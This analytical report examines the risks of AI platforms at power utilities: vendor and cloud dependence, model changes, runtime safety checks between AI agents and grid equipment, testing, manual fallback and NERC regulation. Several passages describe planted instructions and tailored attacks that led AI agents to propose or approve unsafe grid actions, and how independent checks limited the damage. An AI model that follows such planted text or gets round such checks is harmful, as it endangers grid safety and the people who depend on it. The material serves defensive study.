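The history of plant networks supports acting early. Operators still use firewalls to compensate for the weaknesses of Modbus, a protocol from 1979. The claim that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid seems premature, because the named customers of integrated platforms mostly use them for paperwork. But this limited use strengthens the case for acting early, since a utility can give up a document assistant much more easily than a system that schedules its generators. The main objection is that rules written for today's models may not suit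 later ones. Measures that work for any model, such as the ability to switch it off or move to another supplier, avoid most of that problem.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group argues that one attack on the companies and data centres behind AI could spread across many industries.

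### Data centres that leave the grid together

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Utilities are starting to use AI to run the grid, and AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications.

Data centres are already causing trouble for grid operators. In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about large computing loads, which include AI training centres, cryptocurrency miners and ordinary data centres. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, reports that in some events more than 1,000 MW of such load dropped off the grid within seconds, faster than operators can respond.

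In a similar event, which NERC reviewed in January 2025, a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States faulted six times in less than a minute and a half. Each fault briefly lowered the voltage nearby. Backup systems at many data centres counted these dips and, after three within a minute, switched the centres to backup power, where they stayed until someone reconnected them by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. Power stations were then producing more power than customers were using, so frequency and voltage rose until operators corrected them.

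This was a common-cause failure among customers: no single data centre was large enough to disturb the grid much, but many had protection that reacted to the same dips in the same way. NERC now wants grid planners to collect each centre's trip settings, backup design and reconnection times, and wants grid operators to be able to contact these customers directly. It has given grid companies until 3 August to report their progress, though it can't penalise them for ignoring the alert's advice.

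The computers in those data centres kept running on backup power, so an AI platform inside one could have kept working. But backup power sometimes fails. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes how an underground cable fault in October cut the main supply to one of the three data-centre zones in Google's London region. An error in the control logic, which failed to check both the voltage and the actual position of a circuit breaker, made the problem worse. Google's cloud services had problems for about six hours, which affected banks, courts and hospitals.

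The grid and the cloud depend on each other, and this would matter most after a large blackout. Operators restart a grid in stages, bringing up a few power stations and reconnecting customers gradually so that supply and demand stay matched. If the restart plan is on a cloud platform, operators can read it only if the data centre has power and the network is working. Backup generators often have fuel for only a day or two. The utility should therefore keep the plan, and any software it needs for a restart, on computers that run from the control centre's own emergency supply.

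### When the vendor changes the model

A utility can also lose the model it tested without any outage. Suppose it has checked its alarm assistant against 500 past incidents, and the vendor then replaces the underlying model. The assistant still works and may well be better on average, but the test results are for a model the utility no longer uses. Vendors also retire old models, often within a few years of release, while a power transformer can stay in service for 40 years.

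Governments can also force a change. CISA and its partners warn operators that a foreign supplier must obey its own government, even when an order conflicts with the customer's interests. A dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows that using a domestic supplier can also carry political risk.

Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument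 that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The two designations rest on different laws, so both rulings can stand for now. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The majority's concern applies to any hosted model, because whoever runs a model can alter it or restrict its use. That control also protects customers, since it let Microsoft fix EchoLeak without their help. The designation creates a different risk, that some customers may have to replace a model because of a dispute unrelated to how they use it. A utility that supplies a military base would at least need legal advice on whether such a designation affects it.

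### Models a utility can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. A utility can download these and run the model on its own computers without an internet connection. The developer can't change, retire or switch off that copy, so the utility can keep the exact version it tested for as long as its hardware lasts. If the utility uses a hosting company instead, it can move the model to another one if the first raises its prices or fails. These are strong advantages for equipment that changes slowly.

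Many of the best downloadable models are Chinese, which worries some American politicians. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the models' spread among US companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The report calls the trend a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years (The Record, November 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

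A Chinese developer has no remote control over weights that run on a US utility's isolated server, so the argument that it must obey its government is weaker here than for a hosted service. The stronger concern is that training could have given the model a harmful behaviour that the utility's tests might never trigger. A model from any country could have such a behaviour, but a hostile state would have more reason to plant one. If Congress adopts the recommendation, anyone who has built a platform on these models will have to replace them, however well they work.

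Utilities that download a model and run it locally are still exposed to common-cause errors. If ten utilities run the same weights at separate sites, a cloud outage won't stop them all, but a mistake in the model will appear at all ten. The utilities also give up automatic fixes and have to test and install each new version themselves.

### Pinned versions and component lists

Version pinning means staying on a chosen version of a model or program until the customer decides to move. It gives a utility time to rerun its 500 incidents before a new version reaches the control room. With a hosted model, however, the customer can stay on a version only as long as the vendor keeps offering it.

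Version pinning also has to cover everything that can change the system's behaviour. Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay on an older version of its software, but the faulty file still reached them because the version setting didn't apply to detection content. On an AI platform, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, safety filters and search index can all affect behaviour as much as the model version does.

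A short delay wouldn't have helped with Microsoft's defect, which stayed hidden for over three months. Delays are also dangerous when the update fixes a security flaw. One recent urgent fix took five or six days to reach all of Microsoft's servers, and its engineers want the most urgent security fixes to take an hour. A sensible compromise is to install security fixes quickly, starting with a few machines, and to hold back model changes until the utility has tested them.

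CISA and its partners advise operators to ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and for details such as where its AI models run. Asking takes little effort and could reveal that the planning tool, the alarm assistant and the backup for both depend on one cloud region. The component list alone may not show this, so the utility should also ask about hosting companies, login services and underlying models. Even a complete list would not have revealed Microsoft's defect, which occurred only in a configuration that Exchange Online used.

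### Contracts

CISA and its partners suggest that contracts require vendors to explain which AI features a product contains and to tell customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice. They also suggest that contracts let operators control when AI features are on or off, and that operators ask whether the product can run on site or without constant access to the vendor's cloud. The question of cloud access matters even for ordinary plant equipment, because some devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

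A utility should also ask for notice before the vendor retires a model, and for its data in a usable format when the contract ends. Stewart and colleagues point out that some suppliers don't survive as long as the equipment. One remedy is escrow, in which an independent company holds a copy of the software and releases it to customers if the vendor fails.

If a tool costs $120,000 a year, the refund for a day without service is about $330, which wouldn't cover one crew's overtime. A contract also can't require a vendor to break the law, so it offers little protection against a government order.

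Small utilities often have to accept whatever contract the vendor offers. Stewart and colleagues found that these utilities lack the bargaining power to get changes and the freedom to experiment with several products. Buying jointly through a cooperative association would give them more influence and spread the legal fees. Joint buying would also put many of them on the same product, so the association should examine common-cause failures more closely than a single buyer would.

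### Local hosting and a second supplier

Hosting the platform on site removes the cloud as a point of failure, but a small utility may run servers less reliably than Microsoft does. If a cooperative's only server breaks once a year and a replacement takes a week, the platform is down for 168 hours, nearly twice the 88 hours in the earlier example. Large companies have local failures too. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, lists a software bug in JPMorgan Chase's on-site systems that kept customers from logging in for much of 16 November.

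Local hosting makes the most sense for the few functions that a utility needs during a regional emergency. A cooperative could run those on two modest computers and leave the document assistant in the cloud. The computers could still fail, but the failure would affect only that cooperative, so a neighbouring utility could help.

A second supplier helps only as far as it is independent of the first. Suppose a utility has two tools, each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each tool's failures come from a cloud that both use, both are down for about 9.5 hours a year. That is far less than the 88 hours with one tool, but about ten times what the utility may expect.

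Competing products may share a dependency that their names don't reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported problems connecting to Microsoft 365 during the November outage, so an assistant from either could have lost access to a utility's email and files. Physical distance between data centres doesn't guarantee independence either, since drone strikes in March disrupted Amazon data centres in both Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A backup system can even cause an outage. Kerravala attributes one at Workday, a maker of business software, to an unintended connection between its disaster recovery system and its live databases.

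Using two AI suppliers means paying for two licences, testing both systems and training staff on each. A large utility can justify this for a tool that schedules generation. For a small utility, a spreadsheet and last week's plan may be a better backup than a second AI supplier, provided that someone still knows how to use them.

### Exit tests

An exit test shows whether a utility could leave its vendor. Staff export everything from the platform, load it into another tool and try to do a day's planning with it. They record how long this takes and what is missing. The links between records are likely to be missing, because a vendor can hand over every drawing and reading without showing which reading belongs to which transformer.

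A basic test might take two engineers three days a year. Even that is a burden for a cooperative with only two engineers, but cooperatives on the same platform could take turns testing and share the results. The House chairs' report warns that replacing a model could take years, which is a good reason to do the first test before signing a long contract. A cooperative that finds the missing links during a trial can withhold payment until the vendor fixes them.

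## Checking actions and running without the platform

A utility that can leave its vendor at short notice still has to decide many times a day whether to act on the platform's answers. Those answers may rest on false data, a poor model or a planted instruction, and staff often can't tell from the answer alone. They can limit the harm by testing each proposed action before it reaches any equipment and by keeping the plant able to run without the AI.

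### A check between the AI and the equipment

A runtime check is an ordinary program that tests each action just before it happens. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes one for language-model agents. The agent has no login for grid equipment, so every command has to pass through the check:

1. The agent proposes one action in a fixed format, such as opening a named line or setting a generator's output. The program refuses anything outside a short list of commands.
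2. The program applies the action to a model of the grid in its present state and calculates the flow on every line.
3. It compares the result with fixed limits. No line or generator may exceed its rating, no part of the grid may become cut off, and the action may not disconnect more than a set amount of demand.
4. If the result is within every limit, the program releases the command. Otherwise it changes nothing on the grid and sends the proposal, with a list of the broken limits, to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

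The program never reads the text that led the agent to its proposal, so even if an instruction hidden in a supplier's report changes what the agent proposes, it can't change the calculation of whether a line is overloaded.

Rafy tested the check on a simulated 14-bus grid, with a random generator of commands standing in for a language model. In 500 simulated attacks, the generator produced 421 unsafe commands. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases let through 210 of them, and the runtime check let through none. The runtime check typically took well under a millisecond. But Rafy used the same grid model to label commands as unsafe and to check them, so the lack of misses mainly shows that the program works as designed.

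### The Simplex architecture

The design goes back to the older problem of upgrading a factory's software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a better process and proved it on a pilot plant. The software change was minor, but the technician who wrote the original program had left and the last attempt to modify it had brought production down, so the line manager refused to try again.

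Critical systems often run several copies of a controller and act on the majority output, which protects against a broken computer but makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade one copy out of three, the two old copies outvote it and nothing improves. If they upgrade two, the system will act on any errors caused by bugs in the new version.

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs better but hasn't been proved safe, with a simple one that engineers understand thoroughly. A monitor watches the plant and switches to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with new flight-control software as the normal controller and a secondary controller based on the older 747.

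The monitor needs a figure for the plant's safety margin, which Sha and colleagues define as the distance between the states in which a plant normally operates and those in which it suffers damage. Suppose a transformer's oil normally stays below 95 °C and damage starts at 115 °C, a margin of 20 degrees. If the oil can heat up by 8 degrees an hour and the simple controller needs an hour to stop the rise, the monitor has to hand over control to it by 107 °C.

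Engineers now use AI as the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates an AI's capability from its authority, so that even a very capable model can affect the plant only while the runtime check allows it. The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, whose backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground.

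Simplex has two weaknesses on a grid. The first is that a backup designed for the intact plant may no longer work after a physical failure, because, as *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) points out, the failure changes how the plant behaves. A storm that takes out several lines could do this to a grid. The second is that many of the platform's tasks have no simple controller that could take over. If the AI's schedule for tomorrow fails the check, the fallback is a planner or the last approved schedule.

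### Two lines and a 150 MW plan

Suppose two identical lines connect a power station to a town. Each can carry 100 MW, and the AI proposes sending 150 MW. Each line would then carry 75 MW, which looks safe. The check removes one line from its model and calculates again:

flow on the remaining line = 150 MW

rating of the remaining line = 100 MW

The remaining line would be 50% over its rating. If it also tripped, the town would lose the whole supply, so the check rejects the plan. It can also work out the most it would accept. For n identical lines, that is:

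(n − 1) × rating = (2 − 1) × 100 MW = 100 MW

The operator can send 100 MW and get the other 50 MW from generators in the town.

The real limit can be higher than 100 MW, because lines can usually carry extra power for a short time. If each line could carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, and staff could reliably cut the flow to 100 MW within that time, the check could allow 120 MW. The safe limit could also be lower than 100 MW. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) notes that a power-flow calculation cannot show that the grid stays stable after a disturbance. When the first line fails, the power station could fall out of step with the rest of the grid within seconds, even though the second line could carry the power. Finding the stability limit takes a different simulation.

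The check also depends on accurate records. Suppose the records rate both lines at 100 MW, but old connectors limit each one to 80 MW. The check approves a total flow of 100 MW. With both lines working, each carries 50 MW, so the error can stay hidden for years. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 100 MW, which is 25% more than its actual limit.

Rafy found that the check accepted 30.09% of unsafe actions when the true ratings were 20% below those in the model, and 5.63% when the load at each bus was wrong by up to 20% in either direction. Setting every limit 20% below the recorded rating would catch the bad connector, but it would also give up 20 MW on a pair of lines whose records are correct.

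A shared data source can defeat the check even if the ratings are right. Suppose one of the two lines is out for maintenance but the platform still lists it as in service. The AI proposes 100 MW. The check uses the same list, calculates 50 MW on each line and 100 MW on the remaining line if one fails, and approves. But the other line is already carrying everything, and its failure would black out the town. A live reading from each line, sent to the check by a separate route, would show zero on the line that is out.

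### Checking against separate measurements

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested how much separate readings help, using a simulated local power network with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage nearby, so operators sometimes cap the installations' output. The check had to determine whether some of those caps could be lifted without any voltage rising above 1.05 times its nominal value. An attacker falsified the installations' reported data.

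A check that relied on the same data, together with the standard test for bad data, approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Xia's version also read four smart meters at the places where the request would raise the voltage most, and applied a simple rule:

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit + a small tolerance

For example, false data might show the voltage on one street as 1.035 when it is really 1.045. If the request would add 0.010, the ordinary check calculates 1.045 and approves it. A check that uses the meter reading calculates 1.055 and rejects the request.

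Xia's check approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests. Xia also compared the direct rule with feeding the same four readings into the state estimator, and tuned both methods to reject the same share of safe requests. The estimator approach approved 32% of unsafe requests, and the direct rule approved 8%.

The 3.1% figure is too low for an attacker who knows how the check works. Xia designed such attacks and found that the check predicted the voltage rise partly from output figures the attacker could falsify. After Xia fixed this, the tailored attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests past the check, compared with 78% past the estimator with the extra readings. The attacker in these tests could not alter the smart meters, but a real attacker might be able to.

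Xia also put Claude models in charge of proposing actions. The models often compared the estimate with the meters without being told to, but a planted note or a wrong equipment label could still lead them to approve unsafe requests. The enforced check blocked nearly all of these. When the check was an optional tool, the agents used it in at least 93% of episodes, and making it compulsory didn't reduce violations. The check itself had missed the remaining violations, so better measurements would help more than stricter orders to the agent. Making the check compulsory still seems sensible, because an attacker could otherwise try to persuade the agent to skip it.

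### Safety systems outside the platform

If the check approves a bad plan, the last defence is equipment that doesn't use the platform. A protective relay measures the current on its own line and opens a breaker if the current exceeds a set limit, often within a tenth of a second for a serious fault. A reactor's shutdown system and a boiler's relief valve also respond to local conditions without the platform.

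These devices limit damage but can't replace the check. If the two lines are carrying 150 MW and one fails, a relay may disconnect the other before it overheats, which protects the line but still leaves the town without power.

The platform should not be able to change these devices, because an intruder could otherwise use it both to cause a fault and to disable the protection against that fault. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers and tried to install malware on them. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. In December 2025, attackers disabled protection relays at two sites in Poland. A relay can still send its records to the platform, with an engineer changing its settings on site and a colleague checking them.

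Keeping the AI out of the safety system also preserves the basis for the engineers' approval of that system. They tested fixed logic, whereas a platform's models may change several times a year. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

Separate systems can also make mistakes. In the 2003 blackout, the last major line to trip before the failures spread had no fault on it. It tripped because its relay was set in a way that treated heavy load at low voltage as a fault. An AI platform could usefully check relay settings offline for such errors, provided that an engineer reviews the results.

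### BALLAST: a digital twin that approves defences

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues use a runtime check to control BALLAST, their automated defence that keeps changing the network addresses of plant equipment. Each change can delay or lose messages. If that happens while a valve is moving, the valve may stay in the wrong position for a half-second control cycle.

The system widens the digital twin's forecast of tank levels and acidity by an allowance for error and an added safety margin. If any value could then pass its alarm limit, the system blocks the change and the plant keeps its current addresses.

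The researchers connected an emulated network to a simulator of the SWaT water treatment testbed and ran each method 50 times for half an hour. "Control error" is the average squared difference between the acidity and its target, on a common scale.

| Method | Intruder's probes that reached a device | Times a value passed an alarm limit | Control error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed addresses | 99.5% | 0 | 0.042 |
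| RL-MTD, a similar AI defence without a twin | 12.4% | 5 | 0.920 |
| BALLAST | 14.8% | 0 | 0.048 |
| BALLAST without its safety check | Not given | 8 | 1.250 |

The check blocked about 10% of proposed changes. This made BALLAST slightly worse than its rival at hiding the equipment, but kept the plant running almost as steadily as it did with no defence. BALLAST had no safety violations in 50 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% of runs, and the difference from RL-MTD's five falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

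It is also unclear how much the twin itself contributes. Network disturbances last milliseconds, while a tank takes minutes to fill or drain, so a rule that blocks changes whenever a level is near its limit might work as well. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this. A utility should ask for that comparison before buying a twin for this purpose, since a fixed rule is easier to verify and needs no retraining.

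Equipment wear would weaken the check by making the twin less accurate. When the researchers introduced a 10% error in the twin's value for a pump's efficiency, one violation occurred in 50 runs, and with several errors combined, five occurred. The check also blocked more changes, so the share of probes the system detected fell from 94% to 78%. Operators might take fewer alerts as a sign that the network was quiet.

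None of this ran on industrial hardware. In published tests of six commercial network switches, some confirmed a change before it took effect, usually by less than half a second but in rare cases by 22 seconds. With such a delay, a change that BALLAST approved for a calm moment could take effect after conditions had worsened. The team expects the first results with physical controllers in early 2027.

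### When the check is too strict

Every check rejects some safe actions. Xia's check rejected 22% of the safe requests, each of which would have let more solar power onto the grid. The safe requests in that test were all within 1% of the voltage limit, so the check should reject a much smaller share in ordinary use. In the two-line example, the check replaces 50 MW of the power station's output with local generation. If the local power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour, the town pays an extra $1,500 for each hour of protection against a line failure. Most grid operators accept costs of this kind.

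A strict check becomes dangerous when the grid is already unsafe. Suppose the two lines are carrying 150 MW and the AI proposes cutting the flow to 120 MW. A check that accepts only plans of 100 MW or less would reject this and leave the flow at 150 MW. The check should therefore compare each action with doing nothing, and allow one that reduces the danger even if it doesn't remove it.

A limit on disconnecting customers can cause the same problem. Before the 2003 blackout spread, the right action was to cut 1,500 MW of demand, and a check with a lower limit would have blocked it. Rafy's check has such a limit. When he tested it with wrong ratings and loads, he left out cases where the grid was already unsafe before the action, so the test doesn't show how the check would behave in an emergency.

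Having a person review a rejected action also takes time. If a line can stay overloaded for 15 minutes and the operator needs 10 to review the action, only 5 remain to carry it out. Foreseeable emergencies are therefore better left to conventional automation.

The automation must also identify which state is safe, and this can change with the weather. Stewart and colleagues give the example of California, where utilities cut power to some lines in dry, windy conditions because a spark could start a wildfire. The same outage on a calm day would be a failure.

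### Matching safeguards to consequences

A utility can't give every use of AI the same scrutiny. In a report for Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart and colleagues propose ranking uses by the harm a failure could do. For each use, the utility goes through ten types of attack on AI, such as false inputs, poisoned training data and tampered outputs. It assesses how each could affect customers' supply, safety, equipment, private data and costs, and whether staff would still understand the system afterwards. It also considers how long the function could be unavailable and how accurate and fast it has to be.

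The laboratory ranked its four worked examples, with predictive maintenance lowest and autonomous grid control, which includes protection, highest. It didn't rank customer reports in the same way but said they can tolerate more automation. The safeguards in the last column are suggestions based on these rankings.

| Use | What an error could do | Suitable safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly energy report to a customer | Wrong figures, a complaint or a leak of personal data | Automatic sending, with spot checks and access limits |
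| Forecast of transformer failures | A needless replacement or a missed failure | A planner approves the work, and routine inspections continue |
| Autonomous protection | Damaged equipment or a spreading blackout | Conventional relays act, and the AI only helps engineers study them |

A use can move up the ranking without any change to the software. For example, if the utility stops routine inspections because the forecasts seem good, a missed failure becomes much more serious. A customer message saying a fallen line is dead is a safety message, even if the same program also writes the energy reports.

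The laboratory wants a person to supervise any AI that controls a transmission breaker. This works for planned switching, but nobody can approve a command in time when a fault must be cleared in a tenth of a second. For fault protection, the realistic choice is between an AI that acts alone and a conventional relay, which has a far longer track record.

The laboratory also rates the harm of going without AI as high for fault detection, moderate for autonomous control and low for predictive maintenance. Autonomous control has the highest risk and only a moderate benefit, so it is a poor place to start. Fault location carries a moderate to high risk but has a greater benefit, so checking its results should be a better use of effort.

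All these ratings are the judgement of four specialists, who warn that a use could rank differently at another utility. They give no evidence that utilities using the method have fewer incidents. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require a probability for each attack, which nobody could estimate well for systems this new.

### Testing before deployment

CISA and its partners advise operators to test the AI first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. The agencies cite no comparison of operators who followed this order with those who didn't, so the advice rests on engineering judgement. It is still sound, because errors do the least damage when they are found in the early stages.

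Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real controller or relay to a simulator that feeds it signals in real time, so that the device responds as it would in the plant. It can reveal problems such as a command arriving 300 milliseconds late, or the slow network switches that BALLAST's emulation left out. Singh and colleagues say that these tests provide evidence about real code, devices and timing, but can't establish how the system will behave in field conditions that the tests didn't include. They also say that a cyber range, an isolated network for practising attacks, shows nothing about physical safety unless it includes the physical effects of an attack.

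In a red-team exercise, testers play the attacker. Their goal should be a physical result, such as getting the platform to approve 150 MW on the two lines, because this tests more of the system than making the assistant say something forbidden. There is some measured evidence that tailored attacks help, because Xia's exposed a flaw that the standard attacks had missed.

In shadow mode, the AI makes recommendations on live data but nobody acts on them. Stewart and colleagues suggest doing this for some months, then having people approve each action, and finally automating specific functions. Their example of a standard for automation is that 99% of recommendations proved correct. At 20 recommendations a day, that means one error every five days on average, which may be acceptable for draft work orders but not for switching commands. Shadow mode also can't show how operators' behaviour will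 change once they rely on the advice.

Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues propose a more exact schedule for BALLAST. The system would spend 14 days in shadow mode, then 14 days making changes at half the normal maximum rate, with a doubled safety band. Any violation would return the plant to fixed addresses and alert the operator. To pass, the system would need to make 5,000 changes without a violation, which would take almost the full 14 days at the fastest rate allowed, one every four minutes.

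Passing the trial would not rule out one violation every three days. By the 3/n rule, 5,000 changes without a violation show a violation rate below about 0.06% per change, and BALLAST normally makes about 540 changes a day. A water plant might tolerate that rate, since a violation here means passing an alarm limit for a second or more. If each violation could damage equipment, the trial would have to be far longer.

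### Leaving AI mode and returning to it

CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to its non-AI systems. They don't suggest values, which depend on the task. A utility might stop using an AI load forecast when its average error over a day exceeds 5%, and return to it only after the error has stayed below 3% for a week and an engineer has found the cause. With a single threshold of 5%, the utility would keep switching the forecast on and off if its error hovered around that level.

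A known gap in the original Simplex design is that the backup never returns control once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back to the AI and to retrain it while the backup is in control. A handover can also disturb the process if it changes a setting suddenly, for example if the AI has set a pump to 80% and the conventional controller starts at 40%. The conventional controller should therefore start from the pump's present setting and adjust it gradually.

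Forecast errors appear only after the fact, so a utility also needs faster signals. Stewart and colleagues mention that some utilities run a "watchdog" program that tracks the AI's processing time and the health of its input data. They also suggest reverting when the AI reports low confidence. Reported confidence is a weaker signal, because a model can be confident and wrong, especially after someone has tampered with its data.

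Sometimes the utility only needs to return to an earlier version of the AI, called a rollback. To do this, it must keep the old model together with its settings, instructions and search index, and test that they still work with current data. A rollback doesn't remove poisoned records from the historian or undo physical actions. Staff may already have taken a healthy transformer out of service because of a work order from the faulty model, so they should also review everything the model has recommended since it last passed a test.

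### Manual drills and incident plans

An attack in Ukraine gives some evidence that manual fallback works. In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three power distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The distributors restored power within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. They had staff who knew the equipment and could reach it. A utility that has automated its substations and reduced its field crews might take much longer.

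Drills reveal such gaps before an emergency and slow the loss of skills. The agencies note that keeping people involved in decisions maintains training that is critical in an emergency. There seem to be no published trials of control-room staff working without an AI platform, so how often to hold drills is a matter of judgement. In a useful drill, staff switch the platform off for a whole shift and measure something specific, such as whether planners can still submit the next day's generation schedule by noon. If they finish at 2 p.m., the utility needs more practice or a simpler backup tool.

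The agencies also want incident plans to cover attacks on the AI, its possible failures, and how to bypass or replace it. Staff often won't know the cause of an incident at first. For example, a forecast could suddenly go wrong because of a broken sensor, a bad update or an intruder. The plan should therefore let the shift supervisor switch to the fallback without waiting for a diagnosis or the vendor's permission.

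Before anyone restarts or reinstalls the platform, staff should save its logs, the model version and the recent input data, because the attackers in Poland erased much of the evidence on the devices they reset. The plan also needs a list of everything that received the platform's output. For example, if false readings reached the two-line model on Tuesday, the planners who used it on Wednesday have to redo their work.

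## Laws, standards and who enforces them

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. Whether the law requires an operator to adopt any of them depends on what the platform connects to and on the operator's size and country.

Suppose a power company and a nuclear plant use the same platform, which a vendor runs in a cloud company's data centre. The table lists the main binding security rules for each part of this arrangement, first if both customers are in the United States, then if both are in the European Union.

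| Part of the platform | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands to grid equipment | NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards | NIS2, plus the AI Act if the AI is a safety component |
| Connections to reactor systems | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cyber rule | NIS2 and national nuclear rules |
| Network diagrams and relay settings | CIP information rules, for larger systems only | NIS2 |
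| Plans for guarding the reactor | Safeguards-information rules | National secrecy rules |
| Software the vendor sells | CIP supply-chain duties, which fall on the power company | Cyber Resilience Act, which binds the vendor |
| Cloud host | No direct duty under CIP | NIS2 |
| Grid planning studies and forecasts | Mostly none | NIS2 |

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners isn't in the table because it is voluntary. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), which takes electric utilities through five steps for choosing and preparing uses of AI, is left out for the same reason.

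### The 15-minute test

Congress made grid reliability standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the Northeast blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and a utility that breaks one can face a fine of more than $1.5 million a day. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security.

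Under the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, a utility has to identify the programmable devices whose loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm the bulk grid, meaning large power stations and high-voltage lines. A platform that can move load off a large grid transformer could well meet this test. A platform that forecasts whether the transformer will fail in the next month doesn't, even if a wrong forecast persuades staff to disconnect a healthy unit.

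An alarm assistant is harder to classify. If operators rely on it during a fault, a false answer could do harm within minutes, but the utility could argue that a person made the decision. Sometimes the assistant's location determines which requirements apply, because a server on the same protected network as the listed devices has to meet many of the same requirements whatever it does.

Other NERC standards cover grid planning. They require utilities to study possible outages every year and to compare their models with how the grid actually behaved. These standards concern the quality of the studies, and don't require a utility to protect its planning software from intruders or to test an AI model inside it.

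### Equipment outside the stricter tiers

Utilities sort the systems they have identified into high, medium and low impact. The largest control centres are rated high, and power stations of 1,500 MW or more are usually rated medium. For these two tiers, CIP requires safeguards including jump hosts, a second login factor for remote staff and checks on vendors. It requires far fewer for the low tier.

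In its January roadmap for the CIP standards, NERC (2026) found that most of the grid's operational technology is now outside the high and medium tiers. This includes wind and solar farms and equipment that outside companies operate remotely. NERC worries that attackers could cause one large outage by combining many small break-ins, like those in Poland a few weeks earlier.

The roadmap recommends starting work on a rule requiring a second login factor for remote access to low-impact systems. It also recommends a study of encryption for plant data that crosses telephone companies' networks, since CIP protects only the links between control centres. A later review would cover basics such as equipment inventories and patching.

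None of the recommendations is specific to AI, although NERC included attacks on AI among the 34 risks it asked the industry to rank. In NERC's example, poisoned training data makes an automatic voltage system adjust transformers back and forth until customers lose power.

Rules for the low tier are already getting stricter. Since 1 April, utilities have had to apply documented controls to vendors' remote access at low-impact sites, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. In March, FERC approved a further version, CIP-003-11, to reduce the risk of a coordinated attack on many such sites. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) took effect on 26 May, and utilities have about three years to comply. The new version requires them to authenticate remote users but, according to NERC's roadmap, only suggests a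 second factor.

### Why the cloud doesn't fit

The CIP standards assume that a utility owns its computers and can identify each one. For example, a utility must check for security patches for its high- and medium-impact systems at least once every 35 days. It can't do this for a cloud service that moves between thousands of shared machines. *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* (Folkerth, 2026) concludes that device-based standards cannot be applied to cloud services.

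Low-impact systems can already run in the cloud without much legal difficulty, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. Folkerth, who is on the team drafting the cloud rules, describes small companies that control power stations from the cloud and are now growing past 1,500 MW. At that size their control centres become medium impact, so a lawful system can become very hard to defend in an audit even if nobody changes it.

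The drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to revise the existing standards to cover cloud systems, then gave up because too many of them would have had to change. It is now writing a parallel set, the 100-series. A utility could keep following the old standards for systems with no cloud component but would have to follow the new ones for any system that has one. The new standards would set objectives rather than give detailed instructions, and each utility would write a security plan explaining how it meets those objectives.

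About 85 companies commented on the idea, mostly in favour. The team released draft text for comment in July 2026. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, notes that no standard in the series had been approved by August. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that the goal is to finish by the end of 2027. FERC would then have to approve the result.

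The draft keeps the 15-minute test but applies it to services as well as devices. A utility couldn't exclude a service on the grounds that it has a backup. An AI that acts on the grid from a data centre would therefore clearly be covered, but a planning tool in the same data centre still would not be.

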